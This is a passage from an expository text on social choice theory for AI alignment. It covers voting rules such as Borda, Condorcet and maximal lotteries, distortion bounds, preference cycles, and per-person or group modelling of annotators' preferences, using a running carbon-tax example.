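### Leaving disputed pairs unranked

A rule can also leave options unranked when people disagree too much about them. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, sort options into tiers and compare only options in different tiers. The organisers set the largest share of people that any comparison in the result may overrule, from zero to just under half.

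The method draws an arrow from A to B whenever the share of people who consider A at least as good as B exceeds the limit. If a path of arrows leads from A to B and another leads back, the two options go in the same tier. The remaining arrows put the tiers in order. In the cyclic group, the arrows form a circle whatever the limit, so all three answers share one tier.

For the original group, the method returns the full majority ranking with a limit of 49%. With any lower limit, it puts all three answers in one tier, even though all 100 people prefer the balanced summary to declining. If the balanced summary were in a higher tier than declining, stating a view would have to be above declining or below the balanced summary, and either comparison would overrule at least 49 people. So the method can fail to report a unanimous preference, though it never reverses one.

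Kadekodi and colleagues tried the method on five datasets. With the dissent limit just under half, it found a single top option in four of them but a complete ranking in only one. The complete ranking came from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and it required a limit of 48%. In another test, they used the method to combine five people's judgements of whether chatbot conversations were toxic, then trained a classifier on the result. The classifier's average error rate against the judgements of 118 other people was 39.9%, compared with 44.5% for one trained on labels from a version of Borda's rule.

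Adding an option can merge tiers but never reverses a comparison, which preserves part of what independence was meant to protect. Missing answers are a bigger problem, because the method allows for the possibility that they would all have gone the other way. If each person judges only a few of several hundred ideas, as in New York's consultation, everything may end up in one tier.

### Borda against Condorcet

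In the original group, Borda's rule selects the balanced summary, although stating a view is the Condorcet winner.

The simplest argument for Condorcet is that a majority ranks stating a view first. Borda's result also depends on declining, an option that nobody ranks first. If declining were not on the list, stating a view would win by 51 to 49 under either rule. This dependence lets whoever writes the list influence the result, and it gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 49 who rank the balanced summary first really preferred stating a view to declining. If they answered honestly, stating a view would win under Borda, by 151 wins to 149. They could make the balanced summary win by claiming to prefer declining to stating a view.

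Maskin argues that where someone ranks a third option, such as declining, is relevant because it is evidence of how strongly they prefer one of the other two. If someone ranks declining between the balanced summary and stating a view, the gap between those two is probably wide. For any three levels of utility (high, middle and low), putting declining in the middle leaves the other two answers at the high and low levels. Putting it at the bottom leaves them at the high and middle levels, which are closer together. This argument assumes that an observer has no prior reason to expect any option to be at a particular level.

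Maskin therefore proposes a weaker independence condition. It requires the collective order of A and B to stay the same between two sets of ballots only when each person orders A and B the same way in both and places the same number of options between them. This still rules out the vote-splitting in the Republican example. The Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition together with unrestricted domain and several mild conditions, such as treating all people equally and all options equally. The original proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters using a new condition that a small change in people's preferences should not affect the outcome too much.

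The theorem is persuasive only if the third option is informative. The organisers of the carbon consultation chose the options, and they may have known that few people would want the assistant to decline. Suppose they had instead included a rude refusal, which everyone ranked last. The same 100 people, with the same feelings about the other two answers, would then have given stating a view 151 wins and the balanced summary 149. The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected suggest that the minority has more at stake, so the balanced summary may well be the better choice, but it wins under Borda only because of which third option the organisers included.

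An organiser who wants intensity to count could ask people how strongly they prefer one option to another. Maskin objects that nobody can check the answers. Offering someone a choice between A and B can test whether they prefer A, but not by how much, and people have a strong incentive to exaggerate. This objection is serious in an election but weaker in a survey whose participants have little to gain from exaggerating.

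Another argument for Borda is that adding a tied group does not change its result. Suppose nine more people join the original 100. Three rank the answers view, decline, balanced; three rank them decline, balanced, view; and three rank them balanced, view, decline. On their own, these nine form a symmetrical cycle, so any even-handed rule would call a three-way tie. After they join, the balanced summary beats stating a view by 55 to 54 and becomes the Condorcet winner. Under Borda, each answer gains nine wins and the order stays the same. Borda's supporters find it odd that a tied group can change the winner. But six of the nine prefer the balanced summary to stating a view, and someone who cares about head-to-head majorities can reasonably say that their votes on that question should count.

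In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken Arrow's independence condition in a different way, add five widely accepted conditions, and arrive at Split Cycle rather than Borda. Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and keeps the others. It always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so in the original group it gives the result the 51 prefer. The axioms make the disagreement between the two rules more precise, but anyone who already favours one of them can find a weakened independence condition that supports it.

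*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that repeatedly splits the voters into two random groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and selects the rule whose two results agree most often. In the carbon example this would favour Borda, which puts the balanced summary first in any group where fewer than two thirds belong to the larger camp. Condorcet's standard is much less stable. If each half has 50 people, stating a view cannot win a majority in both, because that would take 52 supporters and it has only 51. Stability is useful when a small panel stands in for a large public. But it does not show whether the 51 were entitled to win, and any rule that respects narrow majorities will be unstable when the vote is 51 to 49.

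### How often majorities cycle

Cycles are rare in political elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined ranked ballots and found no Condorcet winner in 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian ones. The two American cases were close. In a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Kemeny's rule would have set aside the 15-vote majority and elected Arab, whereas the city's instant-runoff count elected Worlobah. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the narrowest of the three margins was 46 votes. One likely reason cycles are rare is that many political disputes run along a single line from left to right. If everyone prefers the options nearer their own position on such a line, majorities cannot cycle.

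Condorcet winners are less common in smaller and more varied votes. Todd and Volić also found no Condorcet winner in about 26% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Many of these polls were small, so ties probably account for some of that figure. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found an outright Condorcet winner in 86% of a large collection of rankings, but in only 37% of the rankings of cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some option was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. The collection's "elections" include Formula 1 races and the Tour de France. Opinion surveys can also contain cycles. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported one in 2001 from a poll on whom Danes wanted as prime minister, though a single case doesn't show how common such cycles are.

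Theoretical models give higher figures, especially when there are many options. If every way of dividing a large population among the six rankings of three options is equally likely, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is exactly 1/16, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). Liu and colleagues got about 6% in a simulation of the same case. They also prove that with at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle somewhere among *n* responses is at least 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*) for some positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls like 1/√*n* with three annotators and almost like 1/*n* with a large panel, ignoring logarithmic factors.

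These results hold when every ranking is equally likely. They also hold under a model in which each response has a weight, and each annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so the number of serious rivals to the best response grows with the list. In this model, the population's preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly and therefore contain no cycles. The cycles come from asking a limited number of people about many responses. The results are a good reason to expect cycles in annotation data, but weaker evidence that the public has cyclical preferences.

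Nobody seems to have measured how often people's judgements of AI answers form cycles. The closest evidence is from *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which compares language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its "voters" are measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and it found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. That count is generous, because a subject was included if any set of three measures produced a cycle. The result shows that combining different measures can produce cycles, but not that combining people's judgements does. Some public collections of human feedback cannot reveal cycles, because they compare only two responses to each prompt. To detect them, researchers would have to ask the same people to compare at least three answers to the same contested question.

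## What pairwise answers do not reveal

The preference table leaves out who agrees with whom and how strongly anyone feels. Putting one question each to more people fixes neither problem.

### Who agrees with whom

The two groups above both have tables with only 50–50 splits, but one is divided evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, while the other is spread evenly over all six rankings. In the divided group, B is everybody's second choice, and A and C are each the worst option for half of the people. In the evenly spread group, each option comes last for a third of the people. An organiser looking for a compromise therefore has a good reason to pick B in the divided group but not in the other.

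Two questions per person are enough to tell these groups apart. In the divided group, half of the people prefer A to B and also B to C. In the evenly spread group, only a sixth do, because only the ranking A, B, C fits both answers. If people have consistent rankings and answer without error, two questions each are enough to work out the share of people who hold each ranking of three options, as long as different people get different combinations of pairs. Two questions are no longer enough with four options, because there are 24 possible rankings and so 23 unknown shares, while two-question surveys provide at most 21 independent numbers (six for the single pairs and 15 for the combinations of two pairs).

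*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a single forced choice per person identifies the share of people who choose A, but not how much of the split is lasting disagreement or how many people had no preference and clicked on something anyway. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Different populations can give exactly the same distribution of answers, so no sample is large enough to distinguish them.

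Surveys can count people without a preference directly by offering an abstain button. Saravanan and colleagues can also measure lasting disagreement by asking each person the same question twice. Suppose each person has a fixed chance of choosing A, and their two answers are independent given that chance. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the covariance between first and second answers equals the variance of those chances across the population. For a 50–50 split, it is 0 if each person is equally likely to choose A or B, and 0.25 if half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B.

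### How strongly people feel

Even a complete ranking from every person does not show how strongly they prefer one option to another. The two sets of utilities below both fit the rankings of the original 100 people.

| | View | Balanced | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relaxed majority:** each of the 51 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 51 | 94.9 | 24.5 |
| **Relaxed minority:** each of the 51 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
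| Each of the 49 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Total | 97.55 | 51.55 | 48.02 |

With the relaxed majority, the balanced summary has by far the highest total, because the 51 hardly mind getting their second choice. With the relaxed minority, the option of stating a view wins just as clearly. The rankings are the same in both cases, so Borda, Kemeny and every other rule that uses only rankings must give the same result.

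Noise in people's answers helps a little to reveal how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of choosing A over B is *F*(β(*u*(A) − *u*(B))), where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With β = 5, someone whose utilities differ by 1 picks their preferred option 99% of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks it only 62% of the time. People with mild preferences therefore choose their less preferred option more often. The relaxed majority would do so often enough that stating a view would win only 32 of every 100 comparisons with the balanced summary, compared with 72 in the case of the relaxed minority.

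But this signal is distorted, because the S-shaped curve *F* flattens out. When a person cares ten times as much, their probability of choosing the preferred option is only about four times as far from 50% (49 percentage points instead of 12). Suppose 20% of a population prefer A by a utility difference of 1 and 80% prefer B by 0.1. A wins almost exactly half of the comparisons. The same is true in a second population, where 20% prefer B by 1 and 80% prefer A by 0.1. A slight change to the percentages would make both results exact ties, yet average utility favours A by about 0.12 in the first population and B by about 0.12 in the second.

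Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a construction of this kind to show that one comparison per person cannot identify the option with the highest average utility, even with infinitely many people. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the problem arises for any continuous model of choice, not just Bradley–Terry, once there are two options and two types of people.

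The problem disappears if we assume that utility differences are spread symmetrically around their average. The typical person then prefers the option with the higher average utility, and so does the majority. But neither set of utilities in the carbon example is symmetrical in this way, and I see no general reason for opinions on contested values to be.

### Adding one person's utility to another's

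The totals in the table add numbers from different people, and it is not obvious that this makes sense. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person was more satisfied than another.

A utility of 0.9 for the balanced summary has a testable meaning within one person. The person would be indifferent between that summary for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of their favourite answer and a 10% chance of their least favourite. But the 0 and the 1 at the ends of the scale are a convention. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten would change none of their choices, but it would give them ten times the weight in the total.

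With the relaxed minority, this convention decides the winner. The 49 have utilities between 0.95 and 1. If an organiser rescales everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, nothing changes for the 51, but the 49 now give stating a view 0 and the balanced summary 1. The balanced summary then wins by 51.55 to 51. The case for stating a view therefore depends entirely on the claim that the minority's feelings are much weaker than the majority's, and no amount of information about each person's own choices could establish that.

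The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) states his theorem with four assumptions. Each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough to have utilities of this kind, society's preferences are too, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Only ranking options by the sum of individual utilities meets all four conditions. This is a good argument for adding utilities once they are on a common scale, but it does not provide that scale.

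Statistical models usually fix the scale of utilities by assumption. In the Bradley–Terry model, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, comparisons determine utilities only up to an added constant. An unknown constant for each person doesn't affect how a sum of utilities ranks the options, because it changes every option's total equally. It matters for a rule that prioritises whoever is worst off, because it affects who that is. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums give the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons.

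Pairwise answers do not separate how strongly a person feels from how carefully they answer. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β, which measures how closely a person's answers follow their utilities. But only the product of β and the utility difference affects the answers, so a careful person with mild feelings and a careless person with strong feelings can answer identically. Assuming a common β therefore means interpreting more consistent answers as a sign of stronger feelings.

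I think some rough comparisons between people are still possible, even with a lot of doubt about the scale. In the ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, a balanced answer lowered approval on the favoured side much less than it raised approval on the other side. If the 51 and the 49 felt the same way, stating a view would score higher than a balanced answer only if a point of approval meant more than three times as much to a member of the majority. Someone could believe that, but would need a reason. Totals of 51.55 and 51 are too close to justify the same confidence.

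### How much utility a rule can lose

A rule that can't always pick the option with the highest average utility may still be able to avoid very bad ones. Distortion measures how far short the rule can fall. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the option the rule picks, so a distortion of 2 means that the chosen option always has at least half the highest achievable average utility.

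For the carbon rankings, always stating a view gives a ratio of 1.86 with the relaxed majority (94.9 divided by 51), and always giving the balanced summary gives 1.89 with the relaxed minority. Tossing a coin between the two answers gives about 1.3 in both cases. Because pairwise answers don't distinguish the two cases, the coin toss gives a lower worst-case ratio than always choosing either answer.

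These are only two of the many sets of utilities that fit the rankings, and others are much worse. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, trace the idea of distortion to a 2006 paper by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein. They note that without assumptions about utilities, no rule that always picks a single winner has a finite distortion. With many voters, the best random rule ignores the votes and picks each option with equal probability, so distortion without such assumptions is not much use for choosing a voting rule.

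Gölz and colleagues get more helpful results by assuming the noisy answers described above, which carry some information about intensity. They prove that with one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. Their proof imagines a small minority who give one special option a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The majority give the special option 0 and everything else the same tiny positive utility. With the right size of minority, every pair splits 50–50. The special option is then much better on average than the others, but the data contain no clue about which one it is, and a rule that guesses among many options will nearly always miss it.

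Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound, and the proof is short. Let *s* = β/4, which is the slope of the S-shaped curve at its centre, and let *c* = *F*(β) − ½, which is how far the curve rises as the utility difference goes from 0 to 1. For any utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

*F*(β(*u* − *v*)) − ½ ≤ *su* − *cv*

Let *u* be a person's utility from the lottery's choice and *v* their utility from the best option. Averaged over everyone, the left side becomes the lottery's share of wins against the best option, minus one half. This difference can't be negative, because by definition nothing beats a maximal lottery on average. Therefore *c* times the best option's average utility is at most *s* times the lottery's, and the ratio of the first average to the second is at most *s*/*c*, the formula above.

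The Borda rule, which standard reward modelling follows when scores are unrestricted, has a weaker guarantee. The Borda winner does well against the average opponent but may lose to the best option, so the proof has to apply the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

| β | Chance of choosing the better option when utilities differ by 1 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda |
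|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When β is large, the true figure for Borda lies between about β and this upper bound. All the figures get worse as people answer more reliably, because reliable answers reveal less about how strongly people prefer one option to another. But the figures don't get worse as the number of options grows, as they must in the older theory without noise.

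A rule with a better worst case can still give a worse result in some cases. If the 100 people answered with β = 5, maximal lotteries and Borda would both choose the best option in each case, which is the balanced summary with the relaxed majority and stating a view with the relaxed minority. If they answered without noise, maximal lotteries would choose stating a view in both cases and Borda would choose the balanced summary in both, so each would choose the best option only once.

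Borda's tendency to favour compromises also does not always maximise average utility. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type gives long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet Borda ranks medium first. That is a mistake only if average utility is the right goal. An organiser who cares about spreading utility evenly might well prefer the medium summary, which gives every reader a utility of 1.

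### Keeping a model close to its starting point

Bradley–Terry fitting can cause far more distortion when training limits how far a language model may move from its starting policy, as it usually does. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. It can be unbounded for a given β if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

The proof uses three responses, as in this example with β = 10. Out of every 1,000 people, 999 give response C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. The remaining person gives B a utility of 1 and the other two 0. Nearly all comparisons involve C. A beats C about 6 times in 10,000, mostly because the dissenter is indifferent between them, and B beats C about 10 times in 10,000, because the dissenter prefers B. The fitted model therefore scores B above A, although A's average utility is about 100 times higher.

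Without a limit on training, this would be harmless, because C has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit stops training from making C much more common, the developer must choose between A and B, and the reward model scores B higher.

Nash learning, the method based on maximal lotteries, keeps its original guarantee under the same limit, now relative to the best policy within the permitted distance. The trained policy must at least tie with each of its opponents, and that best policy is one of them, so the short proof above still works.

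The bad example needs training comparisons that differ greatly from the starting model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do when the comparisons match those outputs. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* and analyse training that clips extreme rewards. In their subtitle, they call the standard procedure "a decent utilitarian aligner". I think that fairly corrects anyone who reads the exponential bound as a forecast, but developers who collect comparisons from one model and train another have reason to check how closely the two match.

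### A guarantee for every group

A policy can serve the population well on average and still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) shows how to obtain the optimal distortion bound for many groups at once, using one comparison per person. The method lets the model answer people differently based on groups that the developer lists in advance.

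If the groups don't overlap, the solution is simply to find a maximal lottery for each one. But a person may be young, rural and religious, and can only receive one response. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would mean solving up to 2^*K* problems for *K* groups, each with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery for each listed group. When a person arrives, the algorithm blends the lotteries of that person's groups, then uses the person's answer to one comparison to update those lotteries.

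After enough comparisons, no fixed lottery can beat the resulting policy by much, on average, within any group. The inequality from the previous proof then bounds the loss in each group. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so very small groups still require many people.

The bound is the same as before, and Brodkey and colleagues prove that it can't be improved if membership doesn't help predict preferences. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the limit on training permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the researchers simulated one comparison per respondent and used held-out ratings to measure the results. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary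 Nash learning.

If a system had data on which camp each of the 100 people belonged to, it could state a view to the 51 and give the balanced summary to the 49. Everyone would get a utility of 1 under both sets of utilities, so intensity would no longer matter. But models built for separate camps raise other problems, and many collective decisions, such as whether a city opens a road, have to be the same for everyone.

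### Asking each person for more

The alternative is to collect better data. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much two comparisons per person can add. It describes each option by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features, and assumes the organiser can find two options that differ in any desired combination of features.

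In this setting, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This does not contradict the earlier impossibility result, because Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude. In effect, people differ in what they care about but not in how much they care in total, which removes the uncertainty about intensity that led to the impossibility.

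One comparison per person can't measure inequality. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite. Every question then splits 50–50, whatever the two halves disagree about. An option that avoids the dispute gives everyone a utility of about 0, while an option that takes a side gives one half a gain and the other an equal loss. Both options have the same average utility, and an organiser can't tell from one answer per person which is which.

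Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights, and therefore any measure of welfare that depends on how utilities are spread. Ge and colleagues prove that a single graded question, such as whether the person strongly prefers one option, is also enough for almost any threshold of "strongly". Estimating the finer details requires more respondents, and the result depends on the assumption of equal length.

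Shirali and colleagues do not restrict how intense people's preferences can be, and two answers from the same person then reveal less. They can be used to estimate how much utility differences vary across people, which allows an approximate correction to the usual training method. A full correction needs an answer from every type of person on every pair. Even then, if there are more than three types, a broad class of methods that train the model directly can converge on the right policy only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. In an experiment with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts, this richer data raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

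Asking each person more questions helps only if the rule uses the fact that the answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to Borda and maximal lotteries when people answer several questions each, because both rules add the answers to a table of pairwise results without tracking who gave them.

A survey can also ask the same person about the same pair repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, find that the number of repeats needed to rank options by average utility grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' averages. Simply averaging estimates of each person's utilities can require repeats in proportion to 1/Δ², because the standard estimate is biased for people with extreme preferences.

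One of Aiyer and Shao's better methods uses streaks. If someone chooses A *k* times before first choosing B, their contribution is 1 + ½ + … + 1/*k*. If they start with a streak of Bs instead, the contribution is calculated the same way but is negative. With no cap on the number of questions, the average contribution equals β times the person's utility difference. With a cap, the error shrinks exponentially as the cap rises. They also vary the number of questions at random, so that most people get very few. In one set of simulations, the average was between 1 and 2.24.

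All this assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent. Somebody who remembers their last answer, or who has a settled view on carbon taxes, will give the same answer every time whether they care a little or a lot. Repeats are probably most useful for quick judgements about quality and least useful for contested values. Existing data also rarely contain them. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

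Organisers could also ask people to pick the best of three options. Nobody would pick B in the group divided between A, B, C and C, B, A, but a third would in the evenly spread group, so one question per person is enough to tell the two groups apart. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues have proved that best-of-three answers determine essentially everything in a hidden-utility model whose structure meets suitable conditions. Without noise, though, the answers would still depend only on people's rankings, so the 100 people would split 51 to 49 between stating a view and the balanced summary in both the relaxed-majority and relaxed-minority cases.

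Response times could partly reveal how strong people's preferences are, without extra questions. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answers, so a close decision tends to take longer than an easy one. In the relaxed majority example, the 51 would hesitate between a response that states a view and the balanced summary, while the 49 would answer at once. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices and response times together can recover a population's average preference even when nobody records who gave which answer. The standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, although recording them would take little effort.

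The method runs into the common-scale problem again because it assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering. People who read slowly or like to think things over will seem to care less, and a campaigner who clicks without reading will seem to care a great deal.

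## Modelling people or groups separately

If organisers record who gave each answer, they can model people first and then combine the models. The most detailed approach uses a separate model for each person. Coarser methods use a few types of people, or describe the disagreement without sorting anyone into a group.

### A model for each person

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. In each dilemma the car would kill one of two groups, and the visitor chose which. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could decide new dilemmas.

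"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" first fits a separate Thurstone Case V model to each person's judgements. Each model scores an outcome with a weighted sum of 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. The paper then averages everyone's weights into one summary model, because a self-driving car with a split second to act cannot evaluate a million models. In a new dilemma, the system picks the outcome that scores highest under the summary model.

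Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a wide range of voting rules, including Borda and Copeland, would accept the same outcome when applied to the summary model, so the choice among them doesn't matter at that stage. The rules agree only because averaging has already removed the disagreement between people, leaving rankings that differ only by noise. The averaging step resolves conflicts between people by adding up their utilities on a scale set by the noise in their answers, so someone who answers more consistently counts for more.

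On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model gave the same outcome as a Borda vote based on the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only how well the average approximates the fitted models, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the new dilemmas.

High agreement is expected if people's weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if people form two unequal blocs. Suppose 60% of people share one set of weights and 40% share another of the same overall size, and that the dilemmas vary evenly in every direction. If the blocs disagree about half of all dilemmas, the averaged model sides with the minority in 37% of the disputes. If they disagree about five sixths of all dilemmas, it does so in only about a quarter of the disputes. A majority vote between the individual models would never side with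 the minority, so averaging and voting can give different results. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), a follow-up paper, takes its title from the danger to minorities.

The individual models were also trained on little data. Visitors answered about 14 questions on average, and many different sets of 23 weights fit 14 answers equally well. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features, models trained on 30 comparisons per voter led to the right collective winner among five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6%. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work by Kim and colleagues predicted Moral Machine answers more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's estimate also depends on other people's answers. The drawback is that if someone has unusual views and gives few answers, their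 model will be closer to the average than their actual views are.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked far fewer people far more questions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries, and has volunteers deliver it. The charity's dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations.

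The 23 participants were employees, volunteers, donors and staff of recipient organisations. In an hour-long session, each judged 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 questions. The researchers fitted a Thurstone model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whether the rule or the fitted model should represent them.

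Ten of the 15 people who got that far chose the fitted model. On 50 fresh comparisons, the fitted models predicted 83% of people's answers on average and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. For one volunteer, the fitted model predicted only 56%, while the volunteer's own rule predicted 80%. The director of a shelter kept his rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices, so he did not consider a model that reproduced them more accurately to be a better representative.

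For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. Participants set the weights, on average giving 46% of the vote to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three employees and six donors, each employee's model counted more than eight times as much as each donor's. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

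*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation on 1,760 past donations. It measures inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. The dispatchers' choices scored 68, the algorithm's 42, and random choices 32. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer neighbourhoods, while the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

This is a good result for the charity, but weak evidence for modelling people separately, because the researchers did not compare the individual models with one pooled model. The participants also agreed on a lot, since they all favoured needier recipients and shorter trips and differed mainly over how to balance the two. People could inspect one another's models, which was a clearer benefit. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but started to doubt this when she saw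 how they had weighted travel time.

Both projects were early demonstrations, and critics soon questioned the approach. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines an algorithm for assigning students to schools, argues that aggregating individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Participants in the food charity project, for example, could decide how much travel time mattered, but not whether to spend the money on something other than deliveries, and the people who ate the food had no models in the vote. Much of the later research concerns language models, whose developers rarely have 50 answers from the same person on one topic, so they tend to divide people more coarsely.

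### A few types of people

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing their single average with a mixture of a few models. A mixture assumes that the population contains *K* types of people, each with its own utilities and population share. The data don't show who belongs to which type, so the program alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current utilities to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each type. Then it refits each type's utilities, weighting each person's answers by those probabilities.

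Suppose the program starts the carbon example with two equally common types of people. The first type picks stating a view over either alternative 90% of the time, and the second does so 10% of the time. Someone who picks it once is 9 times as likely to belong to the first type as to the second, and someone who picks it over both alternatives is 81 times as likely. If each of the 100 people gives both answers, the program soon finds the camps of 51 and 49. It can't reliably find them from one answer per person, because different mixtures of types produce the same table.

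The program also finds types where none exist. If people's support for outspoken AI assistants were spread evenly from −1 to 1, a method that assigns each person to the nearer of two group averages would report camps at −0.5 and 0.5, even though people just either side of zero hardly differ. Setting it to find three groups would produce three. Organisers can check whether the types predict answers that weren't used to find them, and whether the same people stay together when *K* changes. Good predictions make the types useful, but they don't show that the public is divided into camps.

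Developers can also group people by demographic traits, which do not depend on the fitting method. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) objects that both kinds of grouping assume people's preferences are stable across contexts. It adds that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very narrowly defined groups may have too little data to train on.

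### A spread of utilities for each response

*Distributional Preference Learning* trains a reward model without sorting people. The model gives each response a range of possible utilities, each with a probability, instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide range as a warning of hidden context, the paper's term for information that affected people's judgements but that the model never received, such as who was judging.

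The idea resembles Thurstone's Case III, which fits the carbon table by giving the answer that states a view a much wider spread than the other two. A cautious developer can use the spread, for instance by ranking each answer by its tenth percentile, the utility it exceeds 90% of the time. The balanced summary then ranks first, because the answer that states a view has by far the worst low-end utilities.

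*Distributional Preference Learning* suggests this kind of caution as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers. On contested values, caution is also a choice about whose objections count, because a rule based on the tenth percentile can reject an answer that a small group hates even if most people love it.

The method does not identify who disagrees or show whether the people who dislike one answer also dislike another. The paper does not establish when its estimated spreads are accurate.

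### Ensembles that reproduce the table

Halpern and colleagues try to preserve disagreement without defining groups. They train a small ensemble of reward models and give each model a weight, with the weights summing to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A to B. Its error is the squared difference between those two numbers, averaged over pairs.

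Two members are enough for the carbon example. One has a weight of 0.51 and ranks the answers as the 51 do, and the other has a weight of 0.49 and ranks them as the 49 do. Here the members match the real camps, but in general they don't have to.

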